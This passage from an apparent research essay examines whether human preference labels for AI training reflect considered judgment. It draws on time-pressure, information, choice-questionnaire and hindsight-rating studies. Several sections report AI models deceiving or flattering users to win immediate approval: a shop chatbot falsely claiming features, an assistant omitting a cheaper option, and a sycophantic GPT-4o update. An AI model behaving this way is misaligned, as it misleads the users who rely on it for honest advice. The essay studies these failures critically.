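Claims about time and generosity have held up even less well. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. In one of their experiments, groups of four strangers each received a small sum and chose how much to put into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so every dollar contributed earned the group two dollars but returned only 50 cents to the contributor. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding.

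The original analysis excluded the many participants who missed the deadline. The difference between the hurried and delayed groups was 15.3 percentage points of the money available without those participants, and 8.6 points with everyone included.

Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories. In the hurried group, 66% took longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5% of the delayed group answered too early. Among people who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed 10.4 points more than the delayed group, which looks like a successful replication, but it contributed 0.4 points less when everyone was included.

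The larger figure probably reflects who remained in the sample. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but dropping two-thirds of one group and hardly anyone from the other makes them different again. Suppose that time pressure has no effect, and that people who can decide within ten seconds happen to contribute 16 points more than everyone else. The hurried group then contains only quick deciders, while the delayed group still contains both kinds of people. The hurried group's average is therefore higher by 66% of 16, or about 10.5 points, which is the difference the laboratories observed.

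Including everyone also has a drawback, because it can dilute a real effect. If a deadline affects only the people who meet it, and only about a third of participants do, a real 10-point effect shrinks to about 3.5 points in the full sample. The result therefore doesn't prove that the effect is exactly zero, but the full sample showed no sign of even a diluted effect. A better solution is to design the task so that nearly everyone can meet the deadline. Suter and Hertwig let people read each dilemma before the clock started, and only three participants missed an answer. Flanagan and colleagues included a practice round.

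Later meta-analyses of cooperation also found little effect. According to De Neys, Rand (2019) found that hurrying people or otherwise favouring intuition increased prosocial choices by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found an average effect that they could no longer detect after excluding six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion over reason. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) reports similar results from the two-response method. Whether people chose generously or selfishly, they had usually made that choice at the first attempt.

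Even at the full 3.1 points, waiting would have only a modest effect on a reward model. If a 60–40 majority became 57–43, the reward gap would shrink from 0.41 to 0.28. Measuring such a change reliably would take many labels, and the same answer would stay ahead in most comparisons.

### Why slow answers aren't necessarily thoughtful

Labeling time alone may be a poor guide to whether a judgment was reflective. Annotation software can record how long each label took, and a developer might treat the slow ones as reflective judgments instead of relying on experiments. Psychologists once made a similar inference, reasoning that utilitarian answers must involve more deliberation because they took longer on average.

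A standard account of quick choices, the drift-diffusion model, shows what is wrong with this. In the model, a person collects evidence for A or B moment by moment. The running total wanders at random but drifts towards the option the person prefers, and they choose when it reaches one of two thresholds. If a is the distance from the starting point to each threshold, v the average speed of the drift towards A and s the amount of noise, then:

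P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The chance of choosing A follows the same S-shaped curve that reward models use. When v is close to zero, the options are about equally attractive and the decision takes longest, on average a²/s². Someone who would choose A 90% of the time takes 73% as long as that, and someone who would choose it 99% of the time takes 43% as long.

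Suppose that half of a group would refuse to throw the passenger overboard 99% of the time, and the other half are equally likely to say yes or no. Nearly all the "yes" answers come from the second half, so they take 0.99 units of time on average, where 1 is the time for an even choice. The "no" answers include the first half's quick refusals, so they average 0.62. "Yes" then looks like the slow, thoughtful answer, even though everyone followed the same process and nobody overrode a first reaction.

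Krajbich and colleagues (2015) studied real choices and found that neither selfish nor unselfish ones were systematically faster once they took into account how strongly people preferred one option. They could also reproduce, remove or reverse the link between speed and selfishness by changing the amounts of money at stake.

People also take longest over moral judgments when the choice is close for them. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, analysed 22,451 judgments by Americans about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They estimated each person's values from their choices and found that people were slowest when those values favoured neither side. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* reports similar results from five datasets on moral dilemmas. Whether people answered "yes" or "no", they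 were slowest when their willingness to give the utilitarian answer matched the difficulty of giving it in that dilemma.

A slow label is therefore better evidence of a close call than of reflection. In the three-day retest of chatbot comparisons, people were least likely to give the same answer again when the choice was close, so a developer who kept only the slowest labels might end up with less stable data.

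In the model, a deadline can also change a group's choices without revealing any hidden first impression. A person in a hurry may settle for less evidence, which brings the thresholds closer. If a halves, someone who would choose A 90% of the time chooses it only 75% of the time, even though their preference has not changed.

### A night to think

Nearly all these experiments compare seconds with minutes, but Whittington and colleagues (1992) gave some people a night to think. They asked households in Anambra State, Nigeria, how much they would pay for better water supplies. Some people answered during the interview, while others heard about the proposed services and answered the next day. Those who had the night to think offered significantly less, both for public taps and for private connections.

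People may be especially likely to revise their answers about how much they would pay for something. Someone asked for a price without warning has probably never considered one, and it is easy to sound generous when no money changes hands. A night to think also allows people to do far more than an extra two minutes in front of a screen. They can work out what their household already spends on water and ask the rest of the family, so their answers may change because of what they learned rather than because they had more time.

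## How much do opinions change when people are given information?

Political scientists measure how much people's opinions depend on what they know in two main ways. They either use ordinary survey data to estimate what people would think if they were better informed, or give some people the facts and compare their answers with the other respondents'.

### Estimating informed opinion from ordinary surveys

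The statistical method needs a survey that records each person's opinion, their background (such as age, income and education) and their score on a short quiz about politics. The researcher fits a regression such as:

P(support) = F(a + bk + cx + dkx)

Here k is the quiz score, from 0 to 1, x is the set of background traits, and F is an S-shaped curve like the one in reward models. The last term lets the effect of knowledge vary with background. The researcher then sets k to 1 for everyone, keeps x unchanged, and averages the predicted answers. This average estimates what the population would say if everyone knew as much as the best-informed people of the same background.

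Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a tram line. Half the residents own their homes and half rent. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume that support changes linearly with the quiz score.

| | Average quiz score | Support at score 0 | Support at score 1 | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 0.7 | 60% | 40% | 46% |
| Renters | 0.3 | 50% | 80% | 59% |

Actual support for the tram is 52.5%, and estimated informed support is 60%. With information, support would fall by 6 points among homeowners and rise by 21 points among renters. Ignoring direction, that is an average change of 13.5 points per resident, but overall support would rise by only 7.5 points because the two changes partly cancel.

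In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels estimated that, in six US presidential elections, the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate was about ten percentage points away from what it would have been if the voter had been fully informed. These errors also partly cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have done with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. The results are evidence against some scholars' arguments that uninformed voters use shortcuts, such as endorsements, to vote as if they were informed, or that their errors at least cancel out. In a later article, *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels described voters' choices as about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

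In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied a similar method to policy questions from 1988 and 1992. Althaus argued that polls often misrepresent the mix of views in a society because some social groups know less about politics than others. For instance, the renters in the example would strongly favour the tram if they knew more about it, but a poll taken today makes them look lukewarm.

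The method's main weakness is that knowledgeable people differ from others in ways the survey doesn't measure. They may be more interested in politics, read different news or have different friends. If those differences affect their opinions, the regression's estimate of the effect of knowledge will include the effect of those differences too. Suppose that half of the gap between well-informed and badly informed renters exists because people who follow local news tend to like public projects regardless of what they know about them. Teaching renters the facts would then raise their support by 10.5 points rather than 21, and the town would end up at about 55% instead of 60%.

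An AI company could use the same method cheaply, for example by giving its annotators a short medical quiz and checking how their scores relate to their labels on medical answers. But if high scorers preferred terse answers, this might be because many of them are nurses who are used to terse writing, not because they know of anything wrong with the longer answers.

### Telling a random half the facts

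An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who learns a fact. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined this approach with traditional survey methods. Facts about specific policies, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid, significantly influenced people's political judgments. Gilens also found that measures of general political knowledge didn't adequately capture this influence. Someone can do well on a general quiz and still be wrong about the crime rate, so the regression method may miss the effect of the facts that matter most for a particular question.

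*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews how economists run experiments that give people information. In a careful version, researchers ask people what they believe about a fact, show the fact to a random half, ask everyone about the belief again and then ask for their opinion. If the information does not change opinions, answers to the second belief question help show whether people rejected the fact or accepted it and kept their opinion.

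One problem the review discusses is the experimenter demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. Annotators could easily do the same. If a form includes a note that answer A contains an error, an annotator may mark A down because she assumes the company wants her to.

These experiments also need a lot of people. A researcher needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift on an evenly split question, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a 10-point shift takes about 390 people in each group.

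### When beliefs change and opinions don't

Americans overestimate the immigrant share of their country's population. In one survey, the average guess was 28%, when the true figure was 12%. People who guess high also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so one might expect correcting the number to soften their views.

In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) ran seven experiments over 11 years to test whether telling people the correct size of the immigrant population changes their attitudes to immigration. People's estimates improved, but their attitudes did not consistently change. In one experiment, the average estimate fell by 6 points among people who read the correct figure and by 11 points among those who guessed before reading it, according to a summary by one of the researchers on the political science site Good Authority.

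A 2016 working paper by Hopkins and colleagues gives detailed results for four of the surveys. People said whether the US should admit more or fewer legal immigrants, on a scale from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot). The table compares people who received the correct figure with people who only guessed. A positive number means the informed group wanted fewer immigrants.

| Survey | What people received | Difference | Standard error |
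|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The figure, after guessing | +0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008 | The figure alone | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | The figure alone | +0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2010, YouGov | The figure alone | +0.04 | 0.10 |

The 2006 survey alone could have led a researcher to conclude that facts backfire, and the 2008 survey alone that they work. Weighting the three "figure alone" results by their precision gives an average of +0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to +0.16). The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the three results differ by more than chance would usually produce. For comparison, strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by 0.58 in the 2010 Knowledge Networks survey.

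Hopkins and colleagues looked for conditions under which the correction would have an effect. In the 2010 surveys, people whose guesses were furthest from the truth did not respond more to the correction than others did. Telling people the immigrant share in their own ZIP code had no detectable effect (a difference of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.13).

Other facts about immigrants have changed opinions more. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) gave half of their American participants five statistics about immigrants, including their numbers and their rates of unemployment and incarceration. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* reports that these participants became more supportive of legal immigrants. For example, they were less likely to say that immigration had brought the country more disadvantages than advantages over the previous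 ten years. N-IUSSP's *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants?*, a short account of the same research, contrasts this with the limited effects of correcting numbers alone. Participants saw all five statistics together, so the experiment can't show which ones changed their opinions.

Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal also ran a follow-up survey a month after their second experiment, and the effects persisted. This makes it less likely that participants had changed their answers merely out of politeness towards the researchers. Persistence also matters for training data. If the effects had worn off within days, an "informed" label would record an opinion that the annotator no longer held by the time anyone trained a model on it.

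Facts about the immigration process may be even more persuasive. *Immigration is difficult* reports that Americans across political and demographic groups know little about how hard it is to immigrate legally. It suggests that explaining this is a more promising way to change policy preferences than disputing people's beliefs about how many immigrants there are or what effects they have.

### Why a fact may leave an opinion alone

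The change in someone's opinion is roughly w × Δb, where Δb is how far a fact moves their belief and w is how much the opinion depends on that belief. In the immigration experiments, Δb was large but opinions changed little, so w must have been small, at least on average.

The correlation between high guesses and hostility to immigration doesn't contradict this. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then guess a number that fits. In that case, correcting the number doesn't change those reasons. A person who learns that 12% of the population was born abroad can also still think that 12% is too many.

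People can also replace one reason with another. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, told Americans the facts about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare and again found only a muted effect on attitudes. They attribute this to motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours) and to "shifting goalposts". For instance, someone who objects to immigrants because of welfare costs might accept that the costs are lower than they thought and then object because of jobs.

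The switch rate could also be high even when the net shift is near zero, but these experiments can't detect that if they record each person's opinion only once.

For annotators, w is probably often large. An annotator who learns that an answer recommends twice the safe dose of a medicine has a direct reason to reject it, because accuracy is part of what she is judging. But a statistic about how many people are vegetarian is unlikely to change her mind about which of two essays on animal rights is better. This is an inference from opinion research, but it suggests spending money to give annotators facts that they lack and care about.

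### The Dutch choice questionnaire

A fact can also have little effect because people read it and forget it before they answer. *An instrument for collecting informed opinions* (Neijens, de Ridder and Saris, 1992) describes a questionnaire designed to prevent this, which contained the relevant information and made people work through it. The researchers developed it in the early 1980s, after the Dutch government had started a national debate on nuclear power and wanted to know what the public thought.

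Respondents had to choose three of six options because any three would supply enough electricity. The options were set amounts of natural gas, oil, coal, nuclear power and wind energy, plus a plan for saving energy. A card for each option listed six to nine consequences, such as effects on prices, health and the climate. Where experts disagreed, the card gave their opinions on the front and the background to the dispute on the back. A steering committee with members from different sides of the debate approved the final wording.

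Respondents then took the following steps:

1. Mark any consequence that doesn't matter to you.
2. Say whether each of the others is an advantage or a disadvantage.
3. Give it a number for its size, where 400 means "neither great nor small".
4. Add up the advantages and the disadvantages of each option.
5. Choose three options, using any rule you like.

Someone filling in the card for natural gas might give 600 to the extra government revenue, an advantage. They might give 400 to more expensive electricity, 300 to the risk to the climate and 200 to acid rain, all disadvantages. Gas would score 600 − 900 = −300, which they could compare with their scores for coal or wind.

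In May 1983 interviewers left the booklet with a representative sample of 1,574 people for a week. It asked a lot of them, but about 81% completed every task, and only 7% returned it blank. Older and less educated people were somewhat less likely to finish, although age and education together explained only 5% of the variation.

Of those who finished, 68% chose exactly the three options that scored best on the numbers they had given. There are 20 ways to choose three options from six, so random choices would have matched only 5% of the time. But people's existing opinions could also have shaped their numbers. Someone who already supported nuclear power could have given its advantages high numbers and its disadvantages low ones, which psychologists call a halo effect.

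*A critical test of the choice questionnaire for collecting informed public opinions* (1997) reports more direct evidence that respondents base their preferences on the information in the form, because changing the information changed their choices. This is reassuring, but it also means that whoever writes the cards can influence the result, which is a good reason to put opponents on the same committee, as the Dutch organisers did.

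An AI company could adapt the form directly. For the user whose colleague took credit for their work, the card for answer A, which advises speaking up at tomorrow's meeting, might list two consequences: the matter would come out quickly, and the colleague might feel humiliated. The card for B might list that a private conversation gives the colleague a way to back down, and that the rest of the team may never learn who did the work. The annotator would weigh each point numerically before choosing. If two annotators disagreed, the company could see which consequence they valued differently, which it can't learn from an ordinary label. It could also recheck labels that contradict the annotator's own numbers.

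The Dutch committee needed only six cards for the whole country, but an AI company collects labels on thousands of different requests, and each pair of answers would need its own cards. Writing them all would be expensive, so the method makes most sense for questions that many users ask or those where a bad answer does serious harm.

### Informing annotators or teaching them a theory

The choice questionnaire let people use any rule they liked, whereas Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately pushed annotators towards particular rules. An algorithm that learns from preference labels relies on an assumption about how people choose, and if that assumption is wrong, it will learn the wrong preferences from the labels. Researchers usually look for a better assumption, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make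 people's choices fit the existing one.

Their participants learned a simple game in which a van drives across a grid. Each ordinary move costs a point, a coin is worth a point, reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. The participants then compared pairs of short paths. Two rules for choosing between them are:

- Score so far: prefer the path that has collected more points.
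- Best play: prefer the path that gives up fewer points compared with the best possible play.

Suppose the van starts eight moves from its destination, where the best possible final score is 43. Path A makes a detour for a coin, which leaves the van on −2 points and nine moves away. Path B drives three moves straight towards the destination, which leaves it on −3 points and five moves away. The best-play rule favours B because B can still finish with 43 points, while A can finish with at most 40, even though A has the higher score so far.

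Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. In one experiment, people saw the relevant numbers for each path but weren't told to use them. In another, participants learned to calculate the numbers, practised with feedback and then had to say which path scored higher. A follow-up gave the same training and then tested people on a different game. The last experiment changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for some people and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for others.

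The table gives the share of labels that matched each rule, first in the comparison group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Score so far | Best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
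| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The effect of the numbers on screen is large and was measured on the most people. The other results are less certain. Each person gave about 50 labels, and the significance tests treated the labels as independent, as if several hundred people had taken part instead of nine or ten. The researchers also excluded and replaced people who seemed not to understand the game. In the same-game training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from the comparison group but only 1 of 11 from the best-play group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

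Labels that fit the assumption better usually helped the algorithm learn what the game rewarded. But it did worse with labels from people trained in the score-so-far rule on the same game than with labels from the comparison group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of the rule.

The numbers on screen steered people, as the training did, so calling the numbers information and the training indoctrination is too simple. Both displays were accurate, but showing the score so far moved labels towards paths that had collected more points, while showing the best-play numbers moved them towards paths that wasted fewer. The best-play numbers probably helped people apply a goal they already had, since everyone knew that the aim was a high final score and the best route is hard to work out. The score so far is much easier to work out, and displaying it drew attention away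 from where the van would end up.

After the same-game experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the best-play rule and 4.2 for the score-so-far rule, yet people's labels followed the two rules equally often. In the new game, average agreement with the score-so-far rule was only slightly higher, at 4.8, but 86% of labels followed it, so many of those labels applied a rule that the annotator only partly accepted.

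Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. This is easier in a game where the researchers have told everyone what each coin and sheep is worth. An annotator who compares two pieces of advice about a colleague has no such point values, and if her guidelines tell her that the more direct answer is always better, her label may reflect the company's values instead of her own. Companies that train annotators with detailed guidelines could ask them the same agreement question afterwards, which would take each person a few seconds.

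## Do people rate AI answers differently once they see the consequences?

When someone asks a chatbot which television to buy, they usually rate the advice before the television arrives, so the rating depends on how good they expect the television to be. Much of that expectation comes from the chatbot, so the chatbot can get a better rating by making the television sound better than it is.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way around this problem that they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The evaluator judges the advice only after seeing a simulation of what happened when the user followed it.

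### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let x be the chatbot's answer, a what the user does next, s a fact that affects how things turn out, and U(s, a) how good the result is for the user. Someone who rates the answer at once is estimating its foresight value:

foresight value = sum over s of b(s | x) × U(s, a)

Here b(s | x) is the probability the evaluator gives to s after reading the answer. The hindsight value replaces this belief with w(s), a probability from a world model, which is a language model that predicts outcomes without seeing the conversation:

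hindsight value = sum over s of w(s) × U(s, a)

This simplifies the original definitions, which cover a series of actions and results. The answer can still affect the hindsight value by changing what the user does, but it can no longer raise it just by changing what the evaluator believes.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K, a very high screen resolution. Buying one that has it is worth +1, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A cheap model has a 20% chance of being 8K. If the chatbot says that it is, and the customer becomes 90% sure, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest answer that leads the customer to buy nothing scores 0 either way, so the false claim scores higher than the honest answer in immediate ratings but lower in hindsight ratings.

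Liang and colleagues argue that this works even when the world model makes mistakes, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user. That removes the reward for lying about the television. But if a world model wrongly predicted that most people who quit their jobs are happier a year later, training would still reward a chatbot for talking users into quitting.

The simulation also has to stop after some number of periods, N. If the simulated outcomes are accurate and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping there can distort the comparison between two answers by at most γ^(N+1) of the gap between the best and worst possible totals. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 31% of that gap after 10 periods and 4% after 30. Advice whose drawbacks appear late therefore needs a long simulation.

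### Training a shop assistant

In the main experiment, a shop offers three items of the same type, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy an item that lacks the feature they need. If they buy an item that has the feature, their utility is the lowest price of any item with that feature divided by the price they paid.

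Liang and colleagues trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 comparisons made by a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than by people. The model played the customer, predicted the outcome of the purchase and judged which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. In one version it judged straight after the conversations, and in the other it was first told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.

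After one round of training on immediate judgments, the average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With hindsight training, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was +0.18. When the small chatbot's own underlying model predicted outcomes instead of the larger one, the utility was still +0.12. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

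Hindsight training didn't always produce full honesty. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81. The outcome showed only that the racks were adjustable, not that a cheaper model had them too. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, which shows the evaluator everything, but in real life people seldom find out what would have happened if they had followed different advice.

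To check the simulated judge, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the language model in all ten. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%, and a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

### What shoppers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, about 100 for each version. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

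| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Average utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight judgments | 3.69 | 3.71 | +0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05 points, which was well within the margin of error of roughly 0.28. After the outcome, the difference was 1.06 points, with a margin of about 0.37. A company that surveyed customers only at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

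Learning the outcome changed these ratings far more than correcting people's beliefs about the size of the immigrant population changed their attitudes to immigration. This is probably because the researchers had told participants exactly what to care about, and they could see from the outcome whether they had got it. Participants spent no money of their own, and the typical session lasted under five minutes.

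The task also has a known right answer, which many value judgments lack. Suppose the user whose colleague took credit for their work speaks up at the meeting, gets the credit and loses a friend. An annotator who learns this still has to decide whether speaking up was worth it, and two annotators could reasonably disagree. Outcomes also depend on luck. In the shop, a bad purchase usually means that the chatbot gave bad information, but sensible advice about a colleague can go wrong because the colleague was in a foul mood. An annotator who sees the outcome may then mark down a good answer. These errors would partly average out over many labels, unless people blame advisers for rare disasters more than the odds justify.

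### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI used immediate judgments in both training and testing the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

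Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model with a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between side-by-side answers and how much they used the model, and the results were good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not yet have a test specifically for sycophancy. It launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

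If people enjoy flattery at first and regret it later, the training caused the problem by relying on first reactions, and a trial that relies on them too will miss it. OpenAI is known to have reconsidered the update, but its users are not. The company monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

### Regret in conversations with Claude

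Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has data closer to users' own regrets. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find conversations that might lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. From 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025, Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

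Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when the conversation showed signs that the user had already adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its advice. In the December conversations, for example, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

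Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were the exception. They still gave more thumbs-up than average, and most expressed no regret. Some had acted on those beliefs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Asking for a rating later won't help if the user never finds out that the answer was wrong.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the shopping experiment because it uses ratings of different conversations rather than two ratings by the same person. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the signs of harmful action often included expressions of regret, so the way conversations were categorized partly explains the low ratings. It also leaves out people who regretted a message but never told Claude.

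The preference for answers that take over the user's judgment did not clearly carry over into Anthropic's training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test requests designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. This selection did not substantially change the share of answers that took over the user's judgment.

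### Asking again after days or weeks

The most direct approach is to ask users again later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,302 people in the UK in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their own health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, so collecting delayed ratings from paid participants is practical.

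By then, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. But the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better, and their general well-being did not differ.

In both groups, people who had followed the advice rated its effect about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. Without the hobby group, this difference could have looked like evidence that personal advice from AI works. It may instead exist because following any advice helps, or because motivated people both follow advice and feel better. A company that collects delayed ratings therefore needs a comparison group.

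Immediate ratings, even when repeated many times, don't ask people about consequences. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. In three of the groups, each person had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. The fourth group had no chatbot. Participants rated the flattering chatbot as more helpful throughout, and they felt increasingly understood by it.

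Users of the flattering chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference was small and exploratory, but ratings of the conversations would not have revealed it. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbot styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They more often said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

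People sometimes still judge an AI favorably after a delay. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7% of people who had used a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup reported a sudden insight immediately afterwards. A week later, the figure was 55.7% among those who responded. In a control group that didn't use the chatbot, it rose from 19.3% to 22.8%. Most of the difference between the groups remained after a week, although dropouts may have affected the later figures.

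Regret can also depend on who people think advised them. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people worked on a data-analysis task with guidance attributed to an AI, an expert or a group of analysts. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 7 how much they regretted relying on it. The median was 5 for the AI and 2 for both the expert and the group. A delayed rating may therefore partly measure what people think of AI in general.

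A user's next message can provide hindsight within seconds. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training a model on these messages. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the complaint shows what was wrong with the answer. The method compares how likely the model was to write each word of its answer before and after seeing the complaint, then trains the model to use the words that became less likely less often. It uses messages that users write anyway, but catches only the mistakes they notice during the conversation.

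*Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for preference datasets with longer time horizons. Real consequences would be harder to collect than simulated ones, because a user can normally act on only one of the two answers being compared. A company could instead give similar users different answers at random and compare their later ratings, but each rating would take weeks and some of the differences would be due to chance. Luettgau et al. and Ibrahim et al. measured what happened to people later, but neither group trained a model on the results.

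## Do people stand by their first answer when asked to reconsider?

A company that doesn't want to wait weeks for consequences can show annotators their earlier labels and ask whether they stand by them. Conflicting labels are the obvious place to start. Suppose an annotator has preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it can't fit all three labels. If the annotator saw them together, she might change one or say she meant them all.

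Researchers have run tests like this since the 1960s, mostly on choices between gambles. Gambles differ greatly from chatbot answers, but decision theory has exact rules, called axioms, for which choices are consistent with each other. Researchers can therefore point out a conflict without saying which choice was wrong.

### Reading the case for the other choice

The independence axiom says roughly that if two options give the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances shouldn't affect the choice between them. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets with these prizes:

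| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safe | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| First pair, risky | $0 | $15 | $10 |
| Second pair, safe | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Second pair, risky | $0 | $15 | $0 |

The two pairs differ only in tickets 26–100, which pay the same for both options in a pair, so someone who obeys the axiom picks the safe option both times or the risky option both times. Many people instead take the certain $10 in the first pair and gamble in the second. The economist Maurice Allais thought this was reasonable. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory included a version of the axiom, made the same pattern of choices when Allais tested him. He then changed his mind, explaining, "I have corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*).

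Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, showed them an argument for the choices they hadn't made, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. Most of them obeyed the axiom in Allais's problem, even though people rated the argument against it as more compelling. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call these results puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

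The first experiment was small and used imaginary money, but researchers later repeated it with 147 people and real payments. Each person again read an argument for the options they hadn't chosen.

| | Obeyed the axiom after reading | Broke it after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed it before | 54 people | 33 people |
| Broke it before | 32 people | 28 people |

The switch rate was 44%, but the number of people breaking the axiom rose only from 60 to 61. Some of the switching may be ordinary inconsistency, since there was no comparison group that chose twice without reading an argument. The arguments did change how people broke the axiom. Before reading them, about as many people broke it in the opposite way (risky first, then safe) as in the way Allais defended. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and 11 followed the opposite one, which no argument had supported.

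### Choosing a rule before breaking it

An argument that comes from the experimenter puts some pressure on people to agree. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by having people choose the rules themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

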